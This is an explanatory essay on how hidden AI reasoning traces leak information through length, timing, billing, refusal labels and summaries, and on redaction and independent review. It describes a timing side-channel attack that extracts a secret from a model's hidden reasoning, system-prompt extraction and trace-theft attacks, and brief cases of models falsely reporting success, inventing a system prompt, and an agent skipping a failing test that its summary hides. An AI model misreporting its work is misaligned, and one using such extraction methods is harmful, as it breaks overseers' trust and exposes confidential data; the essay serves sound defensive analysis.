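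Small inconsistencies are much more dangerous when someone can repeat a query many times. If a filter misses a sensitive passage 10% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a historian with two copies of a document has a 19% chance of seeing the passage, while someone who can make a model repeat the same reasoning 20 times has an 88% chance. An official who receives a suspicious series of requests can also consider what the replies would reveal together, but an automated system does this only if its developers have built it to.

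A requester who gets a Glomar response can appeal, and a judge can demand a sworn explanation and read secret evidence. Users whose model hides its reasoning ordinarily have no comparable right to an independent decision on whether the provider had a good reason. The government safeguard has limits, since judges defer to agencies and MI5 misled three courts before a reporter's recordings exposed it. AI users do have one advantage over those judges. They can send the same kinds of query repeatedly to test whether a provider that promises consistency delivers it, though an attacker looking for exceptions would run the same test.

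## What length, token counts and timing reveal

A provider that hides every reasoning trace reveals nothing by its choice of which to hide, but it can still reveal roughly how long each trace is. A longer trace usually delays the answer, costs more and produces a larger sealed reasoning block. Security researchers call an unintended signal of this kind a side channel.

Suppose the company with the office assistant switches to blanket withholding. A worker asks whether each of two colleagues can take next Friday off. The assistant says yes both times and shows no reasoning, but the first answer takes four seconds and the second fifteen. Perhaps the second colleague's file describes a dispute about absences, and the assistant had to consider it before deciding it made no difference. The withholding rule is simulatable, but the worker could not have predicted the delay, because it depends on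 the file.

### Who can see the length

| Signal | Customer using the API | User of a chat product |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the sealed block | Yes | Usually not |
| Number of reasoning tokens | Yes | Usually not |
| Delay before the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the model reasoned at all | Yes | Sometimes |

OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens. A Claude customer can estimate it by subtracting the tokens in the visible response from the output tokens billed, because Anthropic charges for the full trace as output even when it returns only a summary or an empty field.

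When a model decides whether to reason, a missing reasoning block reveals that it treated the request as easy. An agent's reasoning blocks reveal more, because an agent can reason again after each action. If an assistant opens three files in turn and produces a long sealed block only after the second, the customer can guess that the second file needed the most thought.

A single long delay is weak evidence, however. The model may have misread the question or tried an approach that failed, and the same query can produce a trace of a different length each time. Suppose the office assistant takes more than ten seconds on 60% of questions about colleagues with a dispute on file, and on 20% of questions about everyone else. If 5% of colleagues have a dispute, one slow answer raises the probability from 5% to about 14%. Three slow answers would raise it to 59% if the delays were independent, but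 they may not be, since a colleague with a long file and no dispute could get a slow answer every time.

### Green's experiment

An observer can also make the length depend on a secret. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green described how he did this in a weekend.

Green put a secret in an application's instructions to a model, with a strict order never to reveal it to the user. As the user, he then asked the model to do a simple calculation if a particular bit of the secret was 0 and a very long one if it was 1. He designed the task so that the visible reply would be the same in both cases. The model could do this without breaking its instructions, which restricted what it told the user but not its hidden reasoning.

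The secret was one byte, and Green asked about each of its eight bits ten times, making 80 trials. The sealed blocks fell into a short group and a long group, so he could tell which bits were 0 and which were 1. The model's response time gave a very similar signal, and someone using an ordinary chat window can measure that time without seeing a sealed block.

The same method could work on the purchasing assistant with a confidential price limit, even if the company hides all the assistant's reasoning. The supplier could ask the assistant to think at length whenever a price is above the limit, then find the limit by repeated halving with the same ten questions as before. Errors would slow the supplier only a little. If each reading were wrong 10% of the time, asking every question three times and taking the majority would cut the error rate to about 3%, and asking five times would cut it to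 under 1%.

### Limits of the experiment

Green himself called the test "absurd". He chose a calculation that made the two lengths very different, so the result is weak evidence of how much ordinary questions leak. The attack also reveals nothing if the model always refuses to do calculations that depend on a confidential value.

Green next tried to extract the providers' hidden instructions, known as system prompts, by asking true-or-false questions about one letter at a time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding tools refused to help him, so he used Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which kept reporting successes that turned out to be false. He eventually concluded that GPT and Claude models have no system prompt when a customer uses them through the API. Both still claimed to have one, and invented a plausible text when he pressed them.

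A model can reason as long about an invented secret as about a real one, so a clear difference in reasoning length does not prove that the secret exists. The providers' public chat products do have system prompts, but Green did not test those and left the question as a "maybe".

Green reported his findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them, and he sent his scripts too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications, but said it might add a warning for application developers to its documentation. Green thought the decision was fine, except that it relied on developers to be careful.

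Anthropic's position is reasonable for its own secrets, since the API had no system prompt to steal. It is less reassuring for a company that puts a price limit or a list of employees in an application's instructions. That company would bear the loss, and it may not realize that users can measure hidden reasoning.

### Watching the network

Someone who can see only the encrypted traffic between a user and an AI service can also sometimes identify the topic of a conversation. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft recorded the size and timing of the encrypted packets that 28 language models sent while answering, and trained software to recognize conversations about a sensitive topic, such as money laundering. For many of the models, the software could be set so that every conversation it flagged was about the topic, even when other conversations outnumbered those on the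 topic by 10,000 to 1. At that setting, it caught between 5% and 20% of the conversations on the topic.

Like the employer who had a log of withheld traces but not the questions, this observer does not know what the user asked. The leak harms the user by revealing information about the question.

*Whisper Leak* is about answers streamed piece by piece. A fully hidden trace streams no text, so an eavesdropper sees only a pause while the model reasons. Hiding the trace therefore probably reveals less to an eavesdropper than streaming a summary would, although the length of the pause is still visible.

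### Padding the sealed block

Green points out that better encryption can't remove the length signal, because the signal comes from the model reasoning about a secret. A provider can either disguise the length or prevent the reasoning.

The size of the sealed block is the easiest signal to disguise. The provider can add meaningless data before encrypting the trace, so that every block is the same size, and can send a dummy block when the model skips its reasoning. This doesn't slow the model down, but if traces average 1,000 tokens and the longest is 20,000, padding every block to the maximum size multiplies the data by 20. The customer's software may also have to send each block back with every later message. Rounding up to a few standard sizes adds less data, but the customer can still see which of those sizes each block has.

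Adding a random amount of padding creates even less overhead, but repeated queries defeat it, much as they defeat random denials. Suppose one query produces 200 more reasoning tokens than another, and the provider adds random padding equivalent to 0 to 1,000 tokens to each block. One pair of blocks reveals very little. After 100 repetitions of each query, the padding typically shifts each average by only about 30 tokens from its expected value, so the 200-token difference is clear.

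Random padding works better against an eavesdropper than against a user, because an eavesdropper usually can't make someone else repeat a question. *Whisper Leak* tested random padding and two other defenses and found that each made its attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. After that research, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to streamed responses.

### Rounding or dropping the token count

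Padding a block achieves nothing if the provider reports the exact number of reasoning tokens next to it. The provider could instead report one of three bands, such as short, medium or long. The fewer reports are possible, the less each one can reveal:

| What the provider reports | Possible reports | Most that one report can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count, from 1 to 10,000 | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
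| Count rounded up to the next hundred | 100 | 6.6 bits |
| One of three bands | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible reports. It is an upper limit, and most reports would reveal much less about any particular secret.

Bands hide small, accidental differences well. If the assistant uses 1,200 tokens on one colleague and 1,500 on another, both will probably count as medium. But bands do little against Green's method, which needs only one bit per query. The user can choose a calculation long enough to move the trace from the lowest band to the highest, and 1.6 bits is more than enough to reveal that change.

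If the provider stops reporting token counts, customers can't check what they are paying for or see which queries are expensive. An exact charge for a single query would still reveal its count. At $10 per million tokens, a charge of three cents means 3,000 tokens. Billing only by the month would hide the charge for each query from someone reading the bill, but an attacker could open an account, send the same query 100 times and divide the total by 100.

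To hide the length, the provider would have to charge by length band or set a flat price. Suppose 90 of every 100 queries use 500 reasoning tokens and the other 10 use 9,500. The average is 1,400 tokens. Under a flat price that brings in the same total, customers with easy questions would pay nearly three times as much for reasoning as they do now.

An output limit can also reveal how long the hidden reasoning is. Anthropic lets Claude customers set a strict maximum number of output tokens, and hidden reasoning counts toward it. If a response reaches the maximum before any answer appears, the customer knows that the reasoning was at least that long.

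### Delaying the answer

A provider that hides both the size and the count still reveals the length if it sends each answer as soon as it is ready. Making every answer take the same time would prevent this, but every answer would then take as long as the slowest one. If half of all answers are ready within five seconds and the slowest take two minutes, everyone has to wait two minutes, which few people would accept from an office assistant.

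The provider could release answers only at fixed times, for example 5, 30 or 120 seconds after the question. Fixed release times work like the three bands, with the same limit of 1.6 bits and the same weakness against a user who can choose a long enough calculation. An answer that just misses the second release also waits up to 90 seconds for the third. Random delays add less waiting on average, but a patient user can average them out.

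### Preventing the reasoning

Green suggests that models apply their policies before they reason about a request. For example, a filter could reject any request that makes how long the model thinks depend on whether a confidential value is above a certain number. Such a filter is simulatable as long as it reads the request but not the secret.

He also saw that this is difficult because applying a policy often takes reasoning. A simple, fast filter might recognize the crude request in his experiment, but it would not stop the leak in the leave example, where the worker asked a normal question and the delay came from the colleague's file.

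A filter will also refuse some harmless requests. Anthropic already uses one for a related purpose, to block attempts to make Claude reveal the text of its reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that this filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. Even at that rate, a service could refuse almost 1,000 in every million harmless requests.

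A developer can often avoid the problem by not giving the model the secret. To decide whether someone can take Friday off, the office assistant may need only the number of leave days remaining and the team's schedule. If it can't open the disciplinary records, it won't spend extra time thinking about the dispute, so there is no delay to hide. This won't work for tasks that depend on the secret, but where it does work, it is better than slowing down every answer or making the bill impossible to check.

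### When someone reads the sealed block itself

An observer who measures a sealed block has to infer what it contains and may guess wrong. Direct exposure, in which someone obtains the text inside, removes the need to guess. Attackers hoping to distill the model want the text, because they can't train on its length.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped a distillation attack. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, and that the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 before OpenAI ended the campaign on July 28. OpenAI said the attackers had not broken its encryption. It linked a core group of them to Moonshot but did not publish technical evidence for the link.

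In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* built on earlier work to show that sealed blocks from all three large American providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, could be read. Green had tried to read sealed blocks in May, with little success. In 315,320 blocks from logs that developers had published, the paper reports about one item of personal information or credentials for every 570 blocks. Some traces contained hazardous information even though the model had refused the request in its answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have since tied sealed blocks more closely to the conversations that produced them and added filters that look for leaked reasoning. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time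 against the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

That is a large improvement, although OpenAI measured it with attacks it already knew about. The 16,000 prompts from July would have given the attackers about 8,600 traces at the old test rate and 32 at the new one. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates from early evidence that its own measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

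These protections also affect honest customers. On Anthropic's newest models, a request fails if the customer's software has changed an earlier part of the conversation, which some programs do for good reasons, such as shortening a long history. Anthropic lets developers discard the affected reasoning instead, but warns that the model may then use many more tokens. Since late September, Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate filters block, so customers can be charged for harmless requests that are blocked by mistake.

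These defenses protect the text of a trace but don't hide its length. A user can still use Green's method, since it works within a single conversation and doesn't require opening a sealed block. Anyone who finds a published log can also measure its blocks and see where the model thought longest.

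## Explaining why reasoning was withheld

An explanation of why reasoning was withheld gives away some information deliberately, unlike the accidental leaks from delays and token counts, but it can reveal more than the provider intended. If the office assistant hides its reasoning about a colleague and adds the words "health information", the worker learns that the file concerns the colleague's health rather than, for example, a pay dispute.

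A provider can explain missing reasoning in more or less detail:

| Level | What the worker sees | What the worker can infer |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | An answer without reasoning, as after an easy question | Possibly nothing |
| Bare redaction marker | "Some reasoning is not available" | The file probably contains something sensitive |
| Category label | "Withheld: health information" | It concerns the colleague's health |
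| Written reason | "Withheld because it discusses sick leave in March" | Most of the secret |

### From no sign to a written reason

Withholding reasoning without a marker protects a secret only if reasoning is often missing for other reasons. In the earlier 1,000-query example, the provider withheld 64 traces, 45 of them on a protected subject, so a marker raised the probability of that subject to about 70%. Suppose there were also 400 easy, harmless questions that the model answered without reasoning. Without markers, an observer would see 464 responses with no reasoning, and only about 10% would involve the protected subject. But an observer who knows that a question was hard can rule out the easy ones, which brings the probability back to about 70%.

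Removing part of a trace without marking the gap is riskier. In the chair order, a reader would notice that the assistant subtracted a delivery fee from a budget it had never mentioned. If no one notices the edit, it misleads honest users, who may check the model's work against a trace they wrongly think is complete.

The position of a bare marker can be informative. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe, includes an appendix titled only "[Appendix redacted]". The appendix before it covers levels of protection, and the one after it covers the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A reader might guess that the redacted appendix is about security too. The guess is weak, because the same part of the report includes a list of Claude models.

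A label adds information to the marker. If a provider uses four labels and each is equally likely once it has withheld a trace, the entropy of the label is:

H = 4 × (1/4 × log₂ 4) = 2 bits

The label therefore reveals up to 2 bits beyond the fact of withholding. It reveals less about the trace if the provider sometimes picks the wrong label. In the example, labels on the 64 withheld traces would add at most 0.13 bits per query, averaged over all 1,000 queries.

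Labels are rarely equally likely, however. If one of four labels accounts for 85% of withheld traces and the others for 5% each, an observer learns about 0.85 bits from a label on average, but 4.3 bits from a rare one. A provider that wants to protect unusual secrets should therefore avoid giving them their own labels.

A written reason has no such limit. One chosen from 1,000 equally likely sentences could reveal 10 bits, and a carelessly written one could repeat the secret. But if the provider attaches the same stock sentence to every trace with a given label, the sentence reveals nothing beyond the label.

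### Anthropic's refusal categories

The notices on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hidden reasoning did not name a subject, but Anthropic does label the requests that its newer models' safety filters refuse. Its developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* currently lists five categories and a "null" value for refusals that fit none of them.

| Category | What the filter suspects | Charged if refused before any output |
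|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware or other cyber attacks | No |
| bio | Help with causing biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing a competing AI model | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | A request for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Some other breach of the usage policy | No |
| null | No named category | No |

The category has six possible values, so it can reveal at most 2.6 bits. Each refusal can also include a written explanation, but Anthropic's example, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", gives no information beyond the category.

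These categories describe refused requests, not redacted traces. A customer who wrote the whole request already knows what it contains, so the label mainly reveals how the filter classified it, whereas a label on a redacted trace would describe text the user has never seen.

The distinction is less clear in two cases. The filter can stop a response after the model has started writing it, so the refusal then depends partly on what the model wrote. A request can also include documents that the end user has not seen. If an office assistant reads a colleague's email for a worker and the filter refuses the request under "bio", a developer who shows the worker this label reveals something about the email.

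The form of a refusal also reveals what produced it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a filter's refusal arrives as a normal response with "refusal" as the stop reason, a request that fails an input or copyright check produces an error, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Developers and attackers can both use these differences to tell whether the filter or the model refused.

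Billing can also hint at why a request was refused. In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal before any output was free. In September, Anthropic introduced charges for these refusals to discourage large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, but only in the three categories where it measures few false positives. Someone who can see only the charges, such as an accountant, could infer that a charge for a request with no output meant a refusal in one of these three categories.

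The price list also shows how much Anthropic trusts its filters. It suggests the cyber filter makes more mistakes than the bio filter, so a security engineer whose request is refused has some reason to think the filter was wrong. Anthropic says the list may change as it keeps measuring, and customers would learn from any change that a filter had become more or less accurate.

### Who benefits from a label

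A label lets legitimate users correct a mistake. Suppose a developer's program asks Claude to return its answer with a field called "reasoning", and the filter blocks it. If the block is labelled "reasoning_extraction", the developer can look up the category and find that such fields are a common cause, rather than perhaps spending an afternoon rewording the question. Anthropic advises developers in this situation to ask for a short explanation instead, or to turn on reasoning summaries.

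A label also makes a refusal much easier to contest. Anthropic warns that harmless work in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning can trigger its filters, and for reasoning_extraction it tells developers to contact support if a reworded request still fails. A biologist who knows that the filter flagged a laboratory method as potentially dangerous can explain what the method is for.

The same information helps an observer who is trying to work out the rule. If a prompt mentions both a virus and a piece of code, an attacker who sees only a refusal has to test each part separately. Naming the category shows the attacker which part to change. It could also shorten the search for the threshold at which a filter starts to block.

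The earlier lower bound on the number of queries limits how much labels can help an attacker. Suppose the unknown details of a filter take 100 bits to describe. If the system only allows or refuses each request, a response reveals at most 1 bit, so an attacker needs at least 100 queries. Anthropic's six refusal values give seven possible outcomes, counting an allowed request, so a response reveals at most about 2.8 bits and the minimum falls to 36 queries.

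A saving of nearly two-thirds matters little to someone who can send thousands of queries. Charging for refusals doesn't stop them unless the requests are long. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, 10,000 refused requests of 400 tokens each would cost $40, and the same number of 50,000-token requests would cost $5,000.

Labels on refused requests therefore seem worth including despite their drawbacks. The case for labeling redacted traces is weaker, because the label reveals more and the user, who has usually received an answer, has less to correct. The user also can't tell whether the label is accurate without seeing the trace.

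A provider can avoid most of this conflict by explaining the policy rather than the individual decision. The office assistant could attach the same notice to every question about a colleague: "We never show reasoning about staff, because it may draw on personnel files." Because the rule behind it is simulatable, the worker can already predict when the notice will appear, so even a notice several pages long would reveal nothing about the colleague. A worker who thinks the policy is too broad can still object to it.

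### Itemized reasons and private inspection

Courts have dealt with the same conflict over government records. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), law professor Robert Vaughn asked for the US Civil Service Commission's evaluations of how other agencies managed their staff. The Commission refused, giving only general reasons. The appeals court objected that Vaughn could not argue effectively about documents he had never seen, so the judge had to search them for weaknesses in the government's case.

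The court's solution, now called a Vaughn index, requires an agency to itemize what it is withholding and give a specific justification for each part. For example, an entry might describe a three-page letter between two named officials, give its date and cite the exemption for personal privacy. The requester can then challenge that entry without having read the letter.

An index can disclose too much, since its dates and names may identify a secret meeting. Courts sometimes excuse an agency from numbering or describing its records, and a Glomar response avoids an index. FOIA also generally requires agencies to mark how much they deleted and under which exemption, unless the mark would harm the interest that the exemption protects. For example, one exemption covers confidential sources, so citing it beside a paragraph could reveal that an informer had contributed.

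If an index is not enough, a judge can read the records in private. Congress wrote this power into FOIA in 1974. The judge can then order the records' release, whereas a requester with an index can only argue for it. But private inspection takes a lot of time, and the index was meant partly to spare judges from reading hundreds of pages without guidance.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies a milder version of these rules to certain safety documents that developers of the most powerful AI models must publish. Developers may redact what they need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law does not cover the reasoning traces that users see, and its redaction rule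 does not require anyone outside the company to check whether a redaction was justified.

### Review by a trusted outsider

Some companies have voluntarily let outsiders read redacted safety documents. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic had redacted five passages from the public version. It labeled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons".

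METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) checked whether each label was accurate, whether the redaction struck a reasonable balance, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR mostly approved, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that "public safety and operational security reasons" would be a better label for the fifth passage. This correction made the label more accurate and gave readers a little more information about the hidden text.

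In October 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which had concluded that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They had read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

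Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too confident in Anthropic's monitoring. The review corrected this without publishing the examples. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not investigate how typical the examples were.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change their conclusions. They also called the report's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so Anthropic evidently did not use its veto to block this criticism. But a veto creates the same problem as selective withholding, because readers see only the reviews that the company allows.

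METR had broader access for its next assessment. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

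METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, much like a Vaughn index. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove, which is a limit of such an index.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company's head for the UK and Ireland refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information in a letter of December 4 (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. A judge in a FOIA case could have overruled such a refusal.

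Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers' private judgment is a poor basis for safety standards. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so two competent reviewers could disagree about the same evidence. This objection is strong for broad questions about risk but weaker for narrow tasks, such as checking whether a redacted passage contains instructions for making a weapon.

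### What the verdict reveals

A reviewer's verdict depends on the hidden material, so it reveals something about that material. If METR could say only that the withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, stronger or unchanged, the verdict would reveal at most 1.6 bits. An attacker who read "weaker" would learn that the monitoring has gaps, but not where they are.

Reviewers usually want to say more than one word. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. If every value from 1.00 to 1.99 had been equally likely, that number would reveal 6.6 bits. The figure was useful to the public, who might have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3, and it would hardly help a competitor,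 because it does not show how Anthropic achieved the speedup.

A verdict on an individual case is more dangerous for reasoning traces. In the 1,000-query example, 19 of the 64 withheld traces were withheld by mistake. If a user appeals and an accurate reviewer upholds the decision, the user's estimate of the chance that the trace was protected rises from 70% to 100%. The reviewer could send everyone the same reply and privately have the provider fix the rule, but then users would never learn whether they were right.

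A verdict on a large sample reveals much less about any one trace. A reviewer could read 100 withheld traces chosen at random and report how many the provider should have shown. If the number were zero, the reviewer could be about 95% confident that the provider should have shown fewer than 3% of all withheld traces.

### Publishing only totals

A provider could go further and publish only aggregate withholding rates, such as the share of traces it hid each quarter. These can still help an observer. In the earlier example, one observer was unsure whether the provider was hiding sensitive traces or picking 6.4% at random, and their estimate after a notice was 38%. Publishing the overall rate of 6.4% would not change that estimate, because both rules produce the same rate. But if the provider published the number of mistakes, the observer would learn which rule was in use, because nearly all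 traces withheld at random would be harmless. The estimate would then rise to 70%.

Totals for small groups or short periods can also expose individual decisions. If a live counter of withheld traces goes from 212 to 213 just after a colleague asks a question, anyone watching can guess that the colleague's trace was withheld. Quarterly figures for thousands of users avoid this, and rounding can too. Combining information from several organizations also helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and made a single statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers could not tell from this statement which companies had redacted minor details.

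Aggregate rates are a good way to check whether a provider is withholding more than it used to, but they don't show why a particular trace is missing and reveal little about what the hidden material means. Listing the types of material withheld is slightly better. Lucas Sato of METR explained on the forum LessWrong that the redactions from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 included some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. Readers needed the second statement more than the list. In the October review of Anthropic, a count of the withheld examples would not have revealed that they made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

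## Showing a summary for every query

A provider that shows a summary for every query treats harmless and sensitive traces alike, so it has no individual decisions to explain. The three large American providers come close to this policy for customers who turn summaries on. But their summaries have been less consistent than the policy requires, and even perfectly consistent summaries reveal some of the reasoning.

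### What the policy requires

If every trace gets a summary, the presence of a summary tells an observer nothing. In the 1,000-query example, someone who knew only that a response came with a summary would still put the chance of a protected subject at 5%. This works only under certain conditions:

- The same summarizer, with the same instructions, handles every trace.
- The summaries have similar length and detail. If long traces get long summaries, the summary reveals roughly what a token count would.
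- Nothing marks the summaries that leave something out.
- Every query gets a summary, even an easy one that needed hardly any reasoning.

The first condition matters because summarizers have recognizable styles. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude's summaries were the most concise and GPT-5 mini's the most verbose, while Gemini's contained many human-sounding expressions. If a company sent questions about staff to one provider's model and all other questions to another's, the style of the summaries would reveal the switch.

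The third condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose a summarizer tends to be vague about sensitive material, and writes that the model "considered other relevant factors". If that phrase appears in 40% of summaries of sensitive traces and 4% of the rest, seeing it raises the probability that a trace is sensitive from 5% to about 34%, so the phrase works as a redaction marker. The clue could also be too subtle for a person to notice, like the patterns that Fairoze and colleagues' decoder found in harmless replies.

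### Irregular summaries in practice

When Anthropic launched the Claude 4 models in May 2025, its consumer apps showed users the full reasoning trace unless it was long. A smaller model summarized the long traces, which Anthropic said were about 5% of the total. That September, Anthropic described much the same arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If only long traces are summarized, a summary reveals that the trace was long but not whether it was sensitive. This leak is small, because a signal that appears on 5% of queries can reveal at most 0.29 bits per query on average. The larger weakness is that the summarizer doesn't protect secrets in short traces.

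Anthropic says that the trace summaries its API returns for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models are more verbose in the first few lines, which helps developers improve their prompts. A model that restates a hidden instruction in its reasoning may well do so early, where the summary gives the most detail. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, summarizes from the first word.

Summaries can also be missing. Developers using OpenAI's models reported in 2025 and 2026 that some responses lacked a summary they had requested, and the Codex user who got only headings had a similar complaint. These irregularities may have innocent causes, such as a fault, a product setting or a question that needed little reasoning.

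Some gaps in Claude's summaries depend only on the customer's settings. If the customer forces the model to start by calling a particular tool, the response contains no reasoning item. If the customer changes the reasoning setting partway through a task, the API turns reasoning off for that request without reporting an error. Customers who know these rules can predict the gap, so they learn nothing about the trace from it.

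Unexplained gaps are a bigger problem. A developer could test whether they are linked to sensitive material by sending 200 sensitive questions and 200 harmless ones of similar difficulty. If 18 of the sensitive questions and 6 of the harmless ones got no summary, the difference would probably not be due to chance. An attacker could run the same test and then treat a missing summary as evidence that a question touched on sensitive material.

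### Omitting or replacing a sensitive passage

Even with no irregularities, the summarizer has to do something with a sensitive passage. Consider the worker who asked whether a colleague could take Friday off. The assistant's trace discussed a dispute about absences in the colleague's file and then decided that it made no difference. The summarizer has three options if it is not to reveal the dispute:

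| Option | Summary | What the worker can infer | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open omission | "Checked the leave balance and the team schedule. Some reasoning is omitted." | The file probably contains something sensitive | Yes |
| Silent omission | "Checked the leave balance and the team schedule." | Little, if summaries about other colleagues read the same way | Yes, but incomplete |
| False replacement | "Checked the leave balance, the team schedule and a training day." | Little, unless the worker asks about the training day | No |

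Open omission brings back the redaction marker and everything an observer can learn from it.

Silently omitting the dispute protects the colleague best if the assistant writes the same summary it would have written had the file contained no dispute. It can do that here because the dispute did not affect the answer. The summary is also reasonably honest, since people expect summaries to leave things out.

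Silently omitting a secret works much less well when the secret determined the answer, as the school's budget did for the order of 11 chairs. If the summary leaves out the budget, the volunteer can infer that money was the limit, just as they could from a gap in a trace. The summarizer can prevent this only by misleading the volunteer about why the assistant stopped at 11, for example by falsely writing that the hall holds only 11 chairs.

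A provider can make silent omission more honest by attaching the same notice to every summary: "Summaries may leave out private or hazardous material." The notice is always there, so it reveals nothing about a particular trace. Users still can't tell which summaries are incomplete, but the notice warns them not to treat any summary as a full record.

### Cover stories in databases

Designers of databases for military secrets faced a similar choice in the 1980s. People with different security clearances used these databases, and the designers worried about what users could infer from records they were not allowed to see.

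Suppose a database contains a secret record that a flight is carrying weapons, and a clerk without clearance looks up the flight. If the cargo field is marked "classified", the clerk learns that the cargo is unusual. If the database hides the flight altogether, the clerk may try to create a new flight with the same number. Rejecting the new entry would reveal that the flight exists, while accepting it would create two conflicting records.

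One solution was to store two versions deliberately. The clerk sees that the flight is carrying medical supplies, while someone with clearance can also see the entry for weapons. Database researchers call the false entry a cover story. It hides the secret better than a blank, but the clerk may act on it, for instance by telling a hospital to expect a delivery. Researchers who disliked storing falsehoods proposed showing the word "restricted" instead, which is honest but lets the clerk infer that something is hidden.

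A system that lies also has to keep its lies consistent with its other answers. Suppose it has truthfully told a worker that one of two colleagues is under investigation. If the worker then asks about each of them by name, the system can't deny both without contradicting itself. To lie safely, it would have had to hide that first fact too, even though it didn't reveal which colleague was under investigation.

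A false summary would be especially hard to maintain with Claude because, according to Anthropic, the model doing the reasoning never receives the summary. If the summary mentions an invented training day and the worker asks when it is, the assistant has no record of mentioning one. It may say so, and may even bring up the dispute that the summary was meant to hide.

A false summary from an office assistant would do more harm than good, because its users are mostly colleagues trying to check its work, and it would also make them doubt the true summaries. Cover stories can make sense when a leak could get someone killed and the people they deceive are mostly adversaries.

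### How faithful are summaries?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement in 2025 or 2026 of how often a commercial summary leaves out or misstates something that affected the answer. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's reasoning but gives no figure. Outsiders can rarely check, because they have the summary without the trace.

Javaheri and colleagues extracted full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, using a variant of the attack in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, and also had the summaries the providers returned. They compared how well the traces and the summaries trained another model, but that comparison doesn't show whether the summaries are accurate. A provider could measure accuracy much more easily by having reviewers list the considerations that decided the answer in a sample of traces and check how many appear in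 the summaries.

The main evidence that summarizers leave out sensitive details is indirect. Javaheri and colleagues cite earlier findings that summaries prevent models from leaking secrets such as passwords and API keys. This improves security, but it also shows that a summary can omit something without the reader being able to tell.

O'Shei objects to treating traces as trade secrets, because users pay for the reasoning and a trace often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. For example, a coding agent might decide in its reasoning to skip a test that keeps failing. If the summary mentions only that the agent "finished checking the code", its supervisor may not find out about the skipped test until the software breaks. The provider can still monitor the full trace, but the supervisor has to rely on the provider to notice and report the problem.

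### What summaries still reveal

A summary can contain almost everything in a short trace. In an example from Anthropic, a developer asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the largest number that divides both. The summary gives every step and intermediate number of the calculation. A similar summary of the chair order would include the $510 budget.

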